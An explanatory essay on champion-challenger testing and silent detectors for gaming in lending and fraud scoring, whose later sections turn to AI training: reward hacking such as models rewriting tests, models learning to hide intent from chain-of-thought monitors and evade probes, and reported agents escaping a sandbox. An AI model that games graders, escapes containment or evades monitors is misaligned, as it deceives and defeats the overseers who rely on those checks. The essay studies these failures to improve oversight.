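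The lender also needs a statistic for comparing the two models. Profit per applicant is a better choice than the default rate alone, which would favour a challenger that refuses nearly everyone. The challenger wins only if its profit per applicant exceeds the champion's by more than the minimum the lender chose at the start. In shadow mode there is no separate profit to measure, so analysts often use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. The AUC is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

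A challenger with a higher AUC can still disrupt a client's work when it launches. *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* (Dadok, 2018) describes how the fraud-detection company Sift checks for this. Sift's clients block or review every transaction that scores above a threshold, so a new model that gives more transactions high scores can overwhelm a client's reviewers or block good customers. Sift measures the relative change in the share of transactions above the threshold, because a rise from 20 to 21 per cent means 5 per cent more work, while a rise from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent triples it. If the change is too large to be chance and falls outside an acceptable range, Sift adjusts the new scores or works with the client on new thresholds before the launch.

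The last step is sign-off. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, described this step in *Model Risk Management*, a booklet for examiners that it withdrew in April 2026. The booklet reprinted guidance that banks should compare the forecasts of the original and the adjusted model with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before it could replace the original. Validators were generally supposed to be people who had not developed the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Once they approve a challenger, it becomes the champion, and the bank starts looking for a new challenger.

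### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals also use shadow mode, which they call a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model on new patients in its intended setting without affecting their care.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on new patients and hid the predictions from the doctors treating them. On these patients, the model had an AUC of 0.50 and classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

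The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, the obstruction was more often on the right side, and the image files were in a different format. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Resaving the images in the original format raised it to 0.85. Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was 0.91.

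The random test had missed the fault because all its images came from the original collection. The case is good evidence that a model which affects no decisions can reveal a serious failure, although nobody was gaming anything and the researchers measured the failure using outcomes. Silent trials also end, as did the one at a children's hospital described in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, which ran for the first six months of 2024 and covered 1,052 admissions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* treats the silent phase as a transition to live use and notes that it still has no standard method.

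### What a challenger offers that a detector doesn't

A live split measures how cases turn out under each model, which is what an organisation cares about. When a lender randomly assigns applicants to the two models during the same months, a recession affects both groups alike. This helps a lender that can't tell whether borrowers are exaggerating their incomes or times are harder. If a challenger that relies on payroll records has fewer defaults, the lender learns how much more money it could make without using stated income. A silent detector would only show that the two models disagree more often than they used to.

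Challengers can also collect outcomes that are missing from the lender's records. Jennings, writing as head of FICO's research lab, says in *In a changing market, use decision strategies to learn* that good analytic organisations design some challengers to produce "controlled variation". Such a challenger might accept applicants slightly below the cut-off so that the lender can see how they repay, which is useful even if the challenger is no more profitable than the champion.

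Testing a challenger can be useful even when nobody is gaming the score, because the organisation may find a better model. A detector that never raises an alarm doesn't offer this benefit. A challenger can also use every available feature, whereas reserving features for a detector can make the decision model less accurate, as happened on three of Sethi and colleagues' datasets.

Finally, a bank that runs challengers already has people who build them, validate them and approve promotions. None of this depends on secrecy, because an applicant can't spoil the comparison merely by knowing that a live split is under way.

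Some of the published support comes from companies that sell the software. FICO says that the Canadian bank BMO increased its efficiency by 50 per cent, partly thanks to a champion-challenger "mindset", but doesn't explain how this was measured. The argument from random assignment is much stronger and doesn't depend on vendors' claims.

A challenger and a silent detector may run on the same servers and score the same cases, but their developers build them for different purposes.

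| | Challenger | Silent detector |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Would this model decide better than the champion? | Does the champion's score still mean what it did? |
| Features | Usually the champion's, plus any that improve predictions | As independent of the champion's as possible |
| Training target | The latest outcomes available | Outcomes from a period the organisation trusts |
| Who sees the scores | Developers, validators and managers; in a live split, applicants see its decisions | As few people as possible |
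| Lifetime | Until promotion or rejection | As long as the champion needs watching |
| What counts as success | Better results than the champion | Alarms for real changes and few false ones |
| What happens after success | It becomes the champion | The organisation investigates, and the detector stays out of decisions |

### Whether a challenger can also detect gaming

A bank with a challenger in shadow mode has two scores for every case, so it could track how often they disagree at almost no extra cost. The disagreement would reveal gaming only if gaming affected the two models differently, and the models are usually too similar for that.

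The champion might be a simple points system and the challenger a modern machine-learning model. If both use the same application form, an exaggerated income improves both scores. The newer model may be better at combining income with everything else on the form, but it has no separate evidence that the income is false.

Shared labels cause a similar problem. In fraud screening, a payment that the champion allows and nobody complains about is likely to enter the training data as legitimate. A challenger trained on those data learns to allow such payments too. The two models may then agree more often as the fraud grows, which would reassure anyone monitoring them. The OCC booklet warned banks about a related mistake in benchmarking, which compares a model with an alternative model or data source. A close match counts in the model's favour, but banks should be careful not to take false comfort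 from it.

Fresh outcomes helped only partly in the subprime market. Rajan and colleagues refitted a default model each year, much as a bank would refit a challenger, and this removed less than half of the frozen model's shortfall for 2006 loans. A lender would have been right to promote the refitted model, but it could learn only from the recorded features, which no longer indicated the same kind of borrower. The growing gap between the frozen and refitted models could have served as a warning, but only after enough loans had defaulted to change the refitted model.

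Organisations also have reason to prefer a challenger that behaves like the champion, since clients and staff have built their work around the old scores. This preference could remove the disagreement that a detector needs. Sift's check still allows disagreement because it compares totals, not individual cases. If two models each block 100 out of 10,000 payments, but only 70 of those are the same, their block rates are identical and they disagree on 60 payments. Such a challenger would pass Sift's check at that threshold and could still be informative, but a manager who required agreement on every case would reject it.

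Replacing the challenger also makes it harder to set an alarm, because the alarm depends on knowing the normal disagreement rate, and each new challenger has a different one. A bank that replaces its challenger every six months would have to re-establish the normal range each time, possibly from data that people are already gaming. Some disagreement is also welcome, because a challenger can't improve on the champion without sometimes deciding differently. A disagreement rate of 6 per cent could mean that the challenger is better, that it is worse, or that somebody has learned to get past the champion.

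A successful challenger becomes open to probing once it is promoted, or earlier if it runs in a live split. Suppose a fraud system sends 10 per cent of payments to the challenger at random, and a fraudster has a payment that the champion accepts and the challenger rejects. If he submits it 20 times, the chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. He can then change one feature at a time and see when the rejections stop. Repetition should work here for the same reason that it defeats random noise in a model's answers. A challenger in shadow mode is safe from this until promotion, when every applicant can start to learn what it accepts.

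### A challenger that stays out of decisions

Defenders of the method can answer most of these objections by changing the challenger, but the changes would effectively make it a silent detector. The bank could build the challenger from payment records and local wages instead of the application form, train it on outcomes from before any suspected gaming, keep it in shadow mode and never promote it. The challenger would then have a stable disagreement rate and would not be exposed to probing.

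The old American guidance already described something close to a silent detector. The OCC said validators could develop a benchmark model to track performance over time, using external data such as credit bureau records. So a bank would not need a new department or new software to run a detector. But the OCC also allowed banks to use the benchmark temporarily in place of a failing model. This makes sense if the bank only wants the best available decisions, but it makes gaming harder to detect, because attackers can probe the benchmark once it is making decisions, just when they may be most active.

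A bank can run both a challenger and a detector if it uses them for separate purposes. The challenger should have the latest outcomes and every useful feature, and the bank should promote it when it outperforms the champion. The bank should keep the detector's independent features out of the champion, even when they would improve it. This is hard to do, because someone will eventually show how much money those features could make.

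### American guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on bank models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, issued in 2011. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the examiners' booklet and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

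The regulators kept the main methods but described them much more briefly. They mention benchmarking against other models as one practical way to assess whether a model's design is sound. They define outcomes analysis as comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes, and say that a bank may need to adjust or rebuild a model whose errors persist. They describe ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, the relevance of data or market conditions change. They don't list gaming among these changes, though it could fall under several of them.

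The law firm Orrick compared the two versions in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) and found that the regulators had dropped the specific procedures for benchmarking and the detailed discussion of parallel outcomes analysis, which compares an old and a new model against actual outcomes. The regulators also put less weight on separating the people who validate a model from those who develop it. Challengers still fit many banks' governance practices, but the official guidance now gives less support for using them.

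The Federal Reserve and the other regulators advise banks to assess risk across all their models together, including reliance on common data, assumptions or methods that could make several models fail at once. A champion and a challenger share this weakness if both rely on the income applicants state. A bank that followed this advice would want at least one check that didn't rely on the application form, which supports giving a detector its own data.

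The guidance isn't binding. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against violations of the law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which they call novel and rapidly evolving, but it covers other AI models. A detector that used a language model to read loan applications would probably fall outside it, so the bank would have to decide on controls under its wider risk management. The OCC said in April that the regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

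The guidance could also leave a silent detector with very little oversight. This is an inference, since the regulators don't discuss such detectors. They tell banks to judge how material a model is from its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to business decisions. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may do little more than list it and monitor its performance. A detector makes no decisions about applicants, so a busy risk team could easily rank its exposure as low. But a bank could also reasonably rate the detector as highly material because of its purpose, since the regulators generally treat models that help manage financial risk as riskier than those that don't.

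The rating matters because a broken detector is hard to notice. If the feed of payment records fails or the normal range is far too wide, the detector may raise no alarm, just as it would if nobody were gaming the champion. A broken champion is easier to notice because it leads to bad loans, which somebody will eventually have to explain.

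## The case for using the detector's signal

Every month, a bank that reserves payment records for a silent detector gives up whatever those records could add to its lending decisions, whether or not anyone is gaming the score. If a feature predicts default or fraud well enough to expose gaming, using it in lending decisions could prevent some defaults and fraud today, so critics can fairly say it belongs in the decision model.

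### What hiding a good feature costs

Suppose a card issuer's silent detector uses the delivery address and its decision model does not. A thief uses a stolen card to send a laptop to an address the customer has never used. The detector classifies the payment as fraud, but it has no effect on decisions, and the decision model accepts the payment. The issuer then has to explain to the customer that it had the information to stop the thief and chose not to use it. It could tell her that her loss helps protect other customers later, but she never agreed to that, and the others may never need the protection.

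Hospitals that run silent trials also hide predictions from people who could act on them, but this is easier to justify because the hospitals don't yet know whether the model works and the trial is temporary. In Kwong and colleagues' first trial, the predictions were useless, so the doctors lost nothing by not seeing them. A silent detector, by contrast, is worth running only if it predicts well, and it stays silent for as long as the decision model is in use.

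The loss of accuracy from hiding features depends on the data. In the worst case that Sethi and colleagues found, hiding half the features would add 4,600 mistakes in 100,000 cases, some letting fraud through and others blocking honest customers. On two of their datasets, accuracy did not fall at all. It falls least when two features carry much the same information but people have to fake them separately, such as the income a borrower states and the salary payments into her bank account.

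Security teams also object that a model using every informative feature is harder to evade. Moving features into a detector makes evasion easier for every attacker, including careless ones who would otherwise have given up. Sethi and Kantardzic accept this to avoid data nullification. Their answer works best against patient attackers who return to the same target for years. A company whose attackers mostly move on after a few refusals has less reason to accept that tradeoff.

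As a compromise, the card issuer could have investigators review disagreements after the payments have gone through and warn the customers. The investigators might still stop the laptop from being delivered. But this takes staff time, and fraudsters may notice which parcels never arrive. If investigators respond to every disagreement, the detector is in effect making decisions.

### A break-even calculation

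A lender can compare the cost of hiding features with the losses it would avoid. Let *q* be the chance that an episode of gaming starts in a given month, *L* the monthly loss while it lasts, and *c* the monthly cost of hiding the features. Without a detector, the lender discovers the gaming after *D* months; with one, it does so after *d* months. Hiding the features is worth it if

q × L × (D − d) > c

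The left side is the average monthly saving, since each episode costs *L* less for every month by which the detector shortens it.

An invented lender makes 4,000 loans a month and loses 5,000 on each default. The features it hides would have prevented four defaults a month, so *c* is 20,000. An episode of gaming adds 20 defaults a month, so *L* is 100,000. The lender expects one episode every two years, so *q* is 1/24. Hiding the features saves more than it costs if the detector reveals gaming more than *c* / (*q* × *L*), or 4.8 months, sooner. Revealing it six months sooner saves an average of 25,000 a month, while four months sooner saves only 16,667.

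| Assumption changed | Months of earlier detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| One episode a year | 2.4 |
| One episode every five years | 12 |
| Gaming costs 300,000 a month | 1.6 |
| Hiding costs 40,000 a month | 9.6 |
| The detector catches only half of the episodes | 9.6 |

The detector in this example has to save almost five months, even though the cost of hiding comes from only one loan in a thousand. Saving that much time is hard in card fraud when victims complain within weeks, because *D* may be shorter than five months. It is more realistic in mortgage lending, where the lender may wait a year or two for defaults. But *d* has to include the time the lender takes to confirm an alarm and act on it, which can also be long there.

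The formula treats gaming as equally frequent whether or not the lender hides features, but if the security objection is right, hiding them makes gaming more frequent. Suppose the lender takes eight months to discover gaming without a detector and two months with one. If it uses every feature, gaming costs it an average of (1/24) × 100,000 × 8, or 33,333 a month. If it hides some features and episodes remain as frequent, gaming costs 8,333 a month, a saving of 25,000. But if the weaker decision model makes episodes twice as frequent, gaming costs 16,667 a month, and the saving of 16,667 is less than the 20,000 a month that hiding costs. Hiding pays only if episodes under the weaker model come less often than once every 15 months.

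Rare but very large losses favour the detector. For the invented lender, an error of 6.1 percentage points, the smallest that Rajan and colleagues found for 2006 loans, would mean 244 unexpected defaults a month and a loss of 1.22 million. Even if the lender expected such an episode only once in twenty years, four months' warning would just cover the cost of hiding the detector. But the subprime failure was not strictly gaming, and nobody knows whether a detector would have given four months' warning.

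Most organisations can estimate *c* by testing the decision model with and without the hidden features, but they know *D* only for gaming that they eventually discovered. A manager who compares the measured cost of hiding the features with a guess at the benefit will usually want to use them, even when hiding them would be better.

### The same choice in AI training

AI developers face a similar choice when they train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, an automated grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. Some models learn to score well without doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests meant to check their code. Developers call this reward hacking. Training favours whatever raises the score, so a model can game the grader without intending to deceive anyone.

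Developers can use a monitor, often a second language model, to look for reward hacking. They can keep its score out of training and let people investigate what it flags, which is close to how a silent detector works. Or they can subtract the score from the model's reward, so training discourages whatever the monitor flags. The second method is equivalent to moving the detector's features into the decision model.

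Developers can also act on an alarm without training on it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood.

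A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. Ignoring such an alert to keep the monitor out of decisions would be very hard to justify. The dispute is over whether developers should also train the model to stop triggering alerts.

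### Testing finished models or training on the test

The argument for keeping the test out of training starts with a developer who has many ideas for producing an aligned model, one that reliably does what its developers intend. Only 10 per cent of the ideas work. The developer has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass, but only 10 per cent of misaligned ones do. However, a misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to pass it, and can stay misaligned.

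If the developer trains 1,000 models and uses the test only to reject finished ones, 90 of the 100 aligned models pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If the developer penalises models during training for failing the test, the misaligned ones will probably change slightly and pass.

| Of 1,000 models | Aligned | Misaligned | Share aligned |
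|---|---|---|---|
| All models trained | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passing, if the test only rejects finished models | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Passing, if training includes the test | about 100 | about 900 | about 10% |

The 50 per cent follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the 10 per cent is a judgement about what training would do, which nobody can be sure of. The penalty might make some misaligned models aligned. The two methods give different results because rejection picks from models that developed without regard to the test, while training changes the models until they pass.

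In practice, developers would fall somewhere between the two. They would choose each new idea based on which earlier ones had failed, and each look at the results weakens the test a little. Still, picking among a few finished models puts far less pressure on a test than thousands of training steps that each reward a better result.

Critics of this argument point out that aligned models may be much rarer and tests much worse than it assumes. If only 1 per cent of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, testing raises the chance of alignment from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. This is easier to see with odds:

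odds after passing = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

Odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 99. Even the original test, with its ratio of nine, would raise the chance to only about 8 per cent. Two such tests would raise it to 45 per cent if their errors were independent, but it is hard to know whether they are. A misaligned model that passes one test may be more likely to pass the other.

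Rejecting models is also expensive. In the original example, 18 per cent of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. If a company can afford only one full training run and its model fails, it may release the model anyway or add the test to the training after all. The models may also fail for a shared reason, since the same people thought of most of the ideas. Several failures in a row should then lower the developer's confidence in the next idea.

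Another reply is that developers should sometimes train on a test, even if the arithmetic is right. The odds that a passing model is aligned depend on the share of models that are aligned and on the ratio of an aligned model's chance of passing to a misaligned model's. Training can improve one while damaging the other. Suppose training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 30 per cent, but also makes misaligned models better at passing, so that the ratio falls from nine to three. The odds after passing are then 3/7 × 3, or 9 to 7. That is a 56 per cent chance of alignment, compared with 50 per cent if the test is used only at the end. Even training that made the test useless would be the better choice if it raised the share of aligned models above 50 per cent.

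This could happen if early training on the test shapes a model's behaviour before the model can pass dishonestly. The developer would learn little about the finished model from the test, but that model would be more likely to be aligned. Similarly, if a lender counts savings records in credit scores, some borrowers will start to save and may become better risks, even though the records become less useful for identifying bad ones.

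The reply also suggests using a good test on cheap trial runs to learn which training methods work before starting the expensive run. This gives the developer some use of the signal without training any model on it directly. Experiments are needed to find out how often the signal stays reliable under direct training, and how often the model's behaviour really improves.

### Results of training on monitors

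In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of the chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. The models often stated that they planned to cheat, and a second language model could flag this effectively. But the researchers reported that models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving if training strongly supervises the chain of thought directly.

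Later results were more mixed. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) describes experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Training against a probe produced honest models when the penalty from the probe was large enough and the training also held the model close enough to its starting point. When training allowed the model to change freely, reward hacking and evasion of the probe were common.

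Zhou and Tao worked in that unfavourable range. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems, showing it one test for each problem and keeping others hidden. The model could cheat by writing code that passed the visible test without solving the problem. Before training, they checked four monitors on 256 answers from an earlier run. A language model that judged the text did no better than chance and failed the check. The other three, a probe and two measures of how early the model settles on its final answer, passed with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.78. Zhou and Tao then did three training runs with each monitor that passed.

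| Monitor used in training | Monitor's score at the end | Answers that passed only the visible test |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | None | 98% |
| Probe | Near zero in every run | 95–97% in all three runs |
| Early settling, measured at five points | Median of zero in every run | 16%, 88% and 94% |
| Early settling, measured at one point | Median of zero in every run | 9%, 13% and 93% |

The scores did not show which models were cheating. Two models with the same settings both had a median score of zero, but one cheated on 9 per cent of problems and the other on 93 per cent. Zhou and Tao don't count the better runs as successes, because those models still cheated and might have got worse with more training. Three runs per monitor are also too few to show which monitor is better.

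The probe failed because Zhou and Tao had checked it at one position in the model's output and read it at another during training. Its score was close to zero from the first recorded step, so the model was training almost as if there were no monitor. A developer who looked only at the score could have concluded that the model was behaving well.

Zhou and Tao conclude that developers need a check on behaviour outside the training signal. Their experiment used hidden tests, which show directly whether an answer is right, whereas a silent detector shows only that two models disagree. The experiment therefore supports keeping something in reserve, but it is weaker evidence for detectors than for having true outcomes that training can't affect.

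Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested monitors on more runs, training a small model, Qwen3-4B, ten times in each setting. In their programming task, the model could get full marks by overwriting the tests. When they penalized answers that a probe or a judge (a larger language model) flagged, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models solved far fewer problems than one trained without the loophole.

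A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors that were 70 or 90 per cent accurate did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy. Their mistakes followed no pattern, so the model could not learn to exploit them. The main difficulty with using a real detector's signal is that the detector repeats the same kinds of mistake, which the model can learn to exploit during training.

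Monitors that had played no part in training also became less accurate. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 per cent. Wong and colleagues gave the same models' answers to three other judges, whose accuracy fell by 30 to 34 per cent. They caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate. But the result weakens the idea that a developer can safely train on one monitor and keep a similar one in reserve. The reserve monitor needs to make different mistakes from the one used in training, much as a lender's detector needs different data from the champion.

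### When training on a monitor helped

Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. The trained model solved 12.7 per cent of problems honestly with the weakest judge and 19.4 per cent with the strongest. Letting judges reason before scoring helped one and made another worse. A probe built from examples of the exact kind of cheating seen in the programming task suppressed that cheating well, but the model still showed signs of learning to evade the probe in new runs.

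Easier problems reduced reward hacking even without a monitor. When the model could solve about half of the problems from the start, 60 per cent of unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking, compared with all of them on the standard set, where it could solve 20 per cent. A model that can earn its reward honestly has less to gain from cheating, and Wong and colleagues suggest that the extra correct answers also make training more stable.

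Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the model from hacking. Larger ones suppressed hacking more effectively but strengthened the incentive to evade detection. In the harshest setting, 40 per cent of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. With probes, this removed the signs that the model was learning to change its internal activity, but some models still hacked. Dropping answers flagged by judges brought no benefit.

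They then applied what they had learned to two new tasks. In one, a medical chatbot got half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, a model writing short biographies could score higher by inventing facts. The improved monitors flagged more answers, and the training used easier problems. A stronger model acted as the judge, and they dropped answers that the probe flagged.

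| Task and monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design, against no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction in hacking | Down 22.4%, to the level without the loophole |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2%, to the level without the loophole |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | Down 9% |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2%, which the researchers call full suppression |

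These are large improvements, and in medical chat they came with little or no loss of performance. But the model already agreed with some wrong diagnoses before training, so it still agreed with some even when the rate fell to the level seen without the loophole. Wong and colleagues stress that no method completely removed reward hacking without affecting performance. They tested one small model on loopholes they already knew about. Designing a monitor would be much harder for a developer who doesn't know how a model will cheat.

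Keeping the monitor up to date may matter even more than its initial design. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares probes frozen during training with probes refitted after every change to the model. The researchers used the probes to make two models less harmful: a Llama model whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed, and a Mistral model that had never had such safeguards. They also used probes to make a Qwen model more honest, and tested whether its answers under pressure contradicted its stated beliefs.

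Training against frozen probes quickly stopped helping, as the probes' scores improved while the harmful behaviour largely remained. Training against refitted probes substantially reduced harmful answers and increased honesty. The researchers compared versions that kept at least 95 per cent of the original model's performance on general tests. On the Mistral model, training against refitted probes also balanced safety and usefulness better than a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

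It sometimes produced odd behaviour. The models rarely refused harmful requests and often answered as if asked something harmless. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. This is safer than the original answer, but a user with an innocent question might prefer a refusal to an unrelated answer.

The researchers also checked whether training had hidden the harmful or dishonest content from later probes. They fitted new probes to the finished models, and these detected it about as well as probes on the original models did. So a developer can sometimes train on a signal and still monitor the model afterwards. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents this as evidence against a complete ban on such training. The evidence is good, though it covers two kinds of behaviour in fairly small models.

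A lender would find this method hard to copy. The researchers had 1,500 texts labelled harmful or harmless, and after each change they could run the same texts through the new model to refit the probes. The labels stayed valid because changing the model doesn't change whether a text is harmful. A lender can't rerun last year's applications to see how those borrowers would apply now that people know how to exaggerate their income. It needs new applicants, and it has to wait a year or more to learn whether they repay. The case for using the signal is therefore stronger where an organisation can quickly find out what is true and update its model, as in phishing detection, than where it has to wait to see which loans default.

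### OpenAI's rule on grading reasoning

OpenAI uses some signals in training but tries to keep out one of the most informative. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports one guideline that graders should penalise models that try to exploit their tests, and another that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

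So OpenAI recommends training on what a model does and using its chain of thought only for monitoring. This resembles Sethi and Kantardzic's split of the features, but the developer gives up less. A lender that hides payment records makes worse decisions about today's applicants. A developer can still read the reasoning, investigate it and stop a run because of it, and loses only the chance to reward or punish the reasoning.

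The rule has proved difficult to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found training runs that had graded chains of thought, despite an existing company policy against it. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, all of which OpenAI had released. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy because it still expects that enough grading pressure would make the reasoning less reliable.

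Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The incident therefore gives some support to the view that occasional or weak use of a signal does limited harm. It doesn't show that deliberate and sustained use would be safe, since Baker and colleagues had found the problem under strong supervision.

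Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for the same kind of error that OpenAI made. Redwood argues that these incidents give a misleading picture of how aligned current models are. If a model's reasoning has become misleading, a developer may see poor behaviour and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional.

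OpenAI has since added a check on the signal itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates, during training and again before release, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that states its intention to cheat does better on this measure than one that leaves it out. Such checks could reveal that training had damaged the signal, even if nobody knew a grader had seen the signal.

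## The case for published models and random audits

Some critics object to secrecy itself. When nobody outside an organisation can examine a model, its mistakes can last for years, and the people it harms have nothing specific to challenge. These critics would choose a decision rule that still works when people game it, publish it, and audit random cases to estimate how many people are gaming it. A silent detector is much less open, because it protects the organisation only while outsiders don't know which features it uses.

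### Rules that allow for gaming

In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues model gaming as a game with two moves. The organisation publishes its rule, and then each applicant changes her features if acceptance is worth more to her than the money or effort the change takes. If the organisation can predict these changes, it can choose the rule that gives the fewest wrong decisions after applicants have made them.

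Suppose a lender judges applicants on a single savings score from 1 to 100, with one applicant at each score. Those at 60 or above will repay, and those below won't. For every applicant, a loan is worth the trouble of raising the score by up to 10 points, perhaps by borrowing from relatives for a week, but no more. If the lender accepts everyone at 60 or above, the ten bad risks between 50 and 59 raise their scores and get loans. If it requires 70 instead, the good applicants between 60 and 69 raise their scores to 70, but it isn't worth the trouble for anyone below 60 to do the same. The lender then makes every decision correctly, even though ten of the applicants it accepts gamed the score.

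Those ten had to pay to look better than they were, which is unfair to people who would have repaid anyway. The lender also has to know what gaming costs. If a broker can help some applicants gain 20 points, a threshold of 70 lets in bad risks who would otherwise score as low as 50, while a threshold of 80 shuts out good applicants between 60 and 69 who have no broker. No threshold works if lying costs nothing, which was nearly the case for the low-documentation mortgages that Jiang and colleagues studied.

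An organisation can also design a measure so that a known trick has no effect. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, consider online platforms that must keep the average harmfulness score of their recommendations below a limit. A platform can lower its average by showing a differently worded version of a harmful post, if the classifier scores that version lower. Under their proposal, the auditor puts equivalent versions in a group and gives them all the highest score in that group.

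In the worked example, every harmful group contains a version that scores at least 0.85, but one harmful version scores only 0.10. With a limit of 0.20 on the average, the new measure guarantees that harmful posts make up at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5 per cent, of recommendations. The ordinary measure gives no guarantee, because its upper bound is 0.20/0.10, or 200 per cent. The new measure's guarantee doesn't cover new versions that the auditor has not grouped. A lender could do something similar by using the lower of an applicant's stated income and the income in payroll records, but it would then have to put those records into the decision model.

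### When people have to guess the rule

Keeping the rule secret can make decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies applicants who can't see the rule and try to infer it from what happened to other people. In the savings example, everyone might believe the threshold is 67 when it is 70. Good applicants between 60 and 66 raise their scores to 67, those between 67 and 69 think they already qualify, and the lender refuses them all.

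| Actual threshold | What applicants believe | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60, published | 60 | 10 bad risks accepted |
| 70, published | 70 | None |
| 70, hidden | 67 | 10 good applicants refused |
| 70, hidden | 75 | 5 good applicants refused |
| 60, hidden | 57 | None |

Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error from hiding the rule the "price of opacity", and they give a condition under which it is always positive. A rule designed to account for gaming relies on good applicants responding to it correctly, which they can't do if they don't know the rule. Secrecy is still tempting because, as the last row shows, a lender with a naive threshold of 60 does better by hiding it, but only until applicants discover the threshold.

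This argument is much stronger against hidden decision models than against silent detectors. Applicants don't have to satisfy a silent detector to get a loan, so good applicants lose nothing by guessing its rule wrongly. But they can still be harmed if the lender reserves useful features for the detector, because that makes the decision model weaker.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

American bank regulators have argued about secrecy for years. The Federal Reserve regularly estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the results have helped set each bank's stress capital buffer since 2020. The buffer is the fall in the bank's main capital ratio from the start of the test to its lowest point, plus a year of planned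 dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. If the ratio falls from 12 to 9.5 per cent and planned dividends come to 0.5 per cent, the buffer is 3 per cent.

The Federal Reserve published the recession scenarios every February and some information about its models, but not the full models. The models were secret but not silent, because each bank saw its results every year. A bank could use those results to work out which assets the models treated leniently, then hold more of them to reduce the capital it needed. Attackers never see a silent detector's results and have no such reason to satisfy it.

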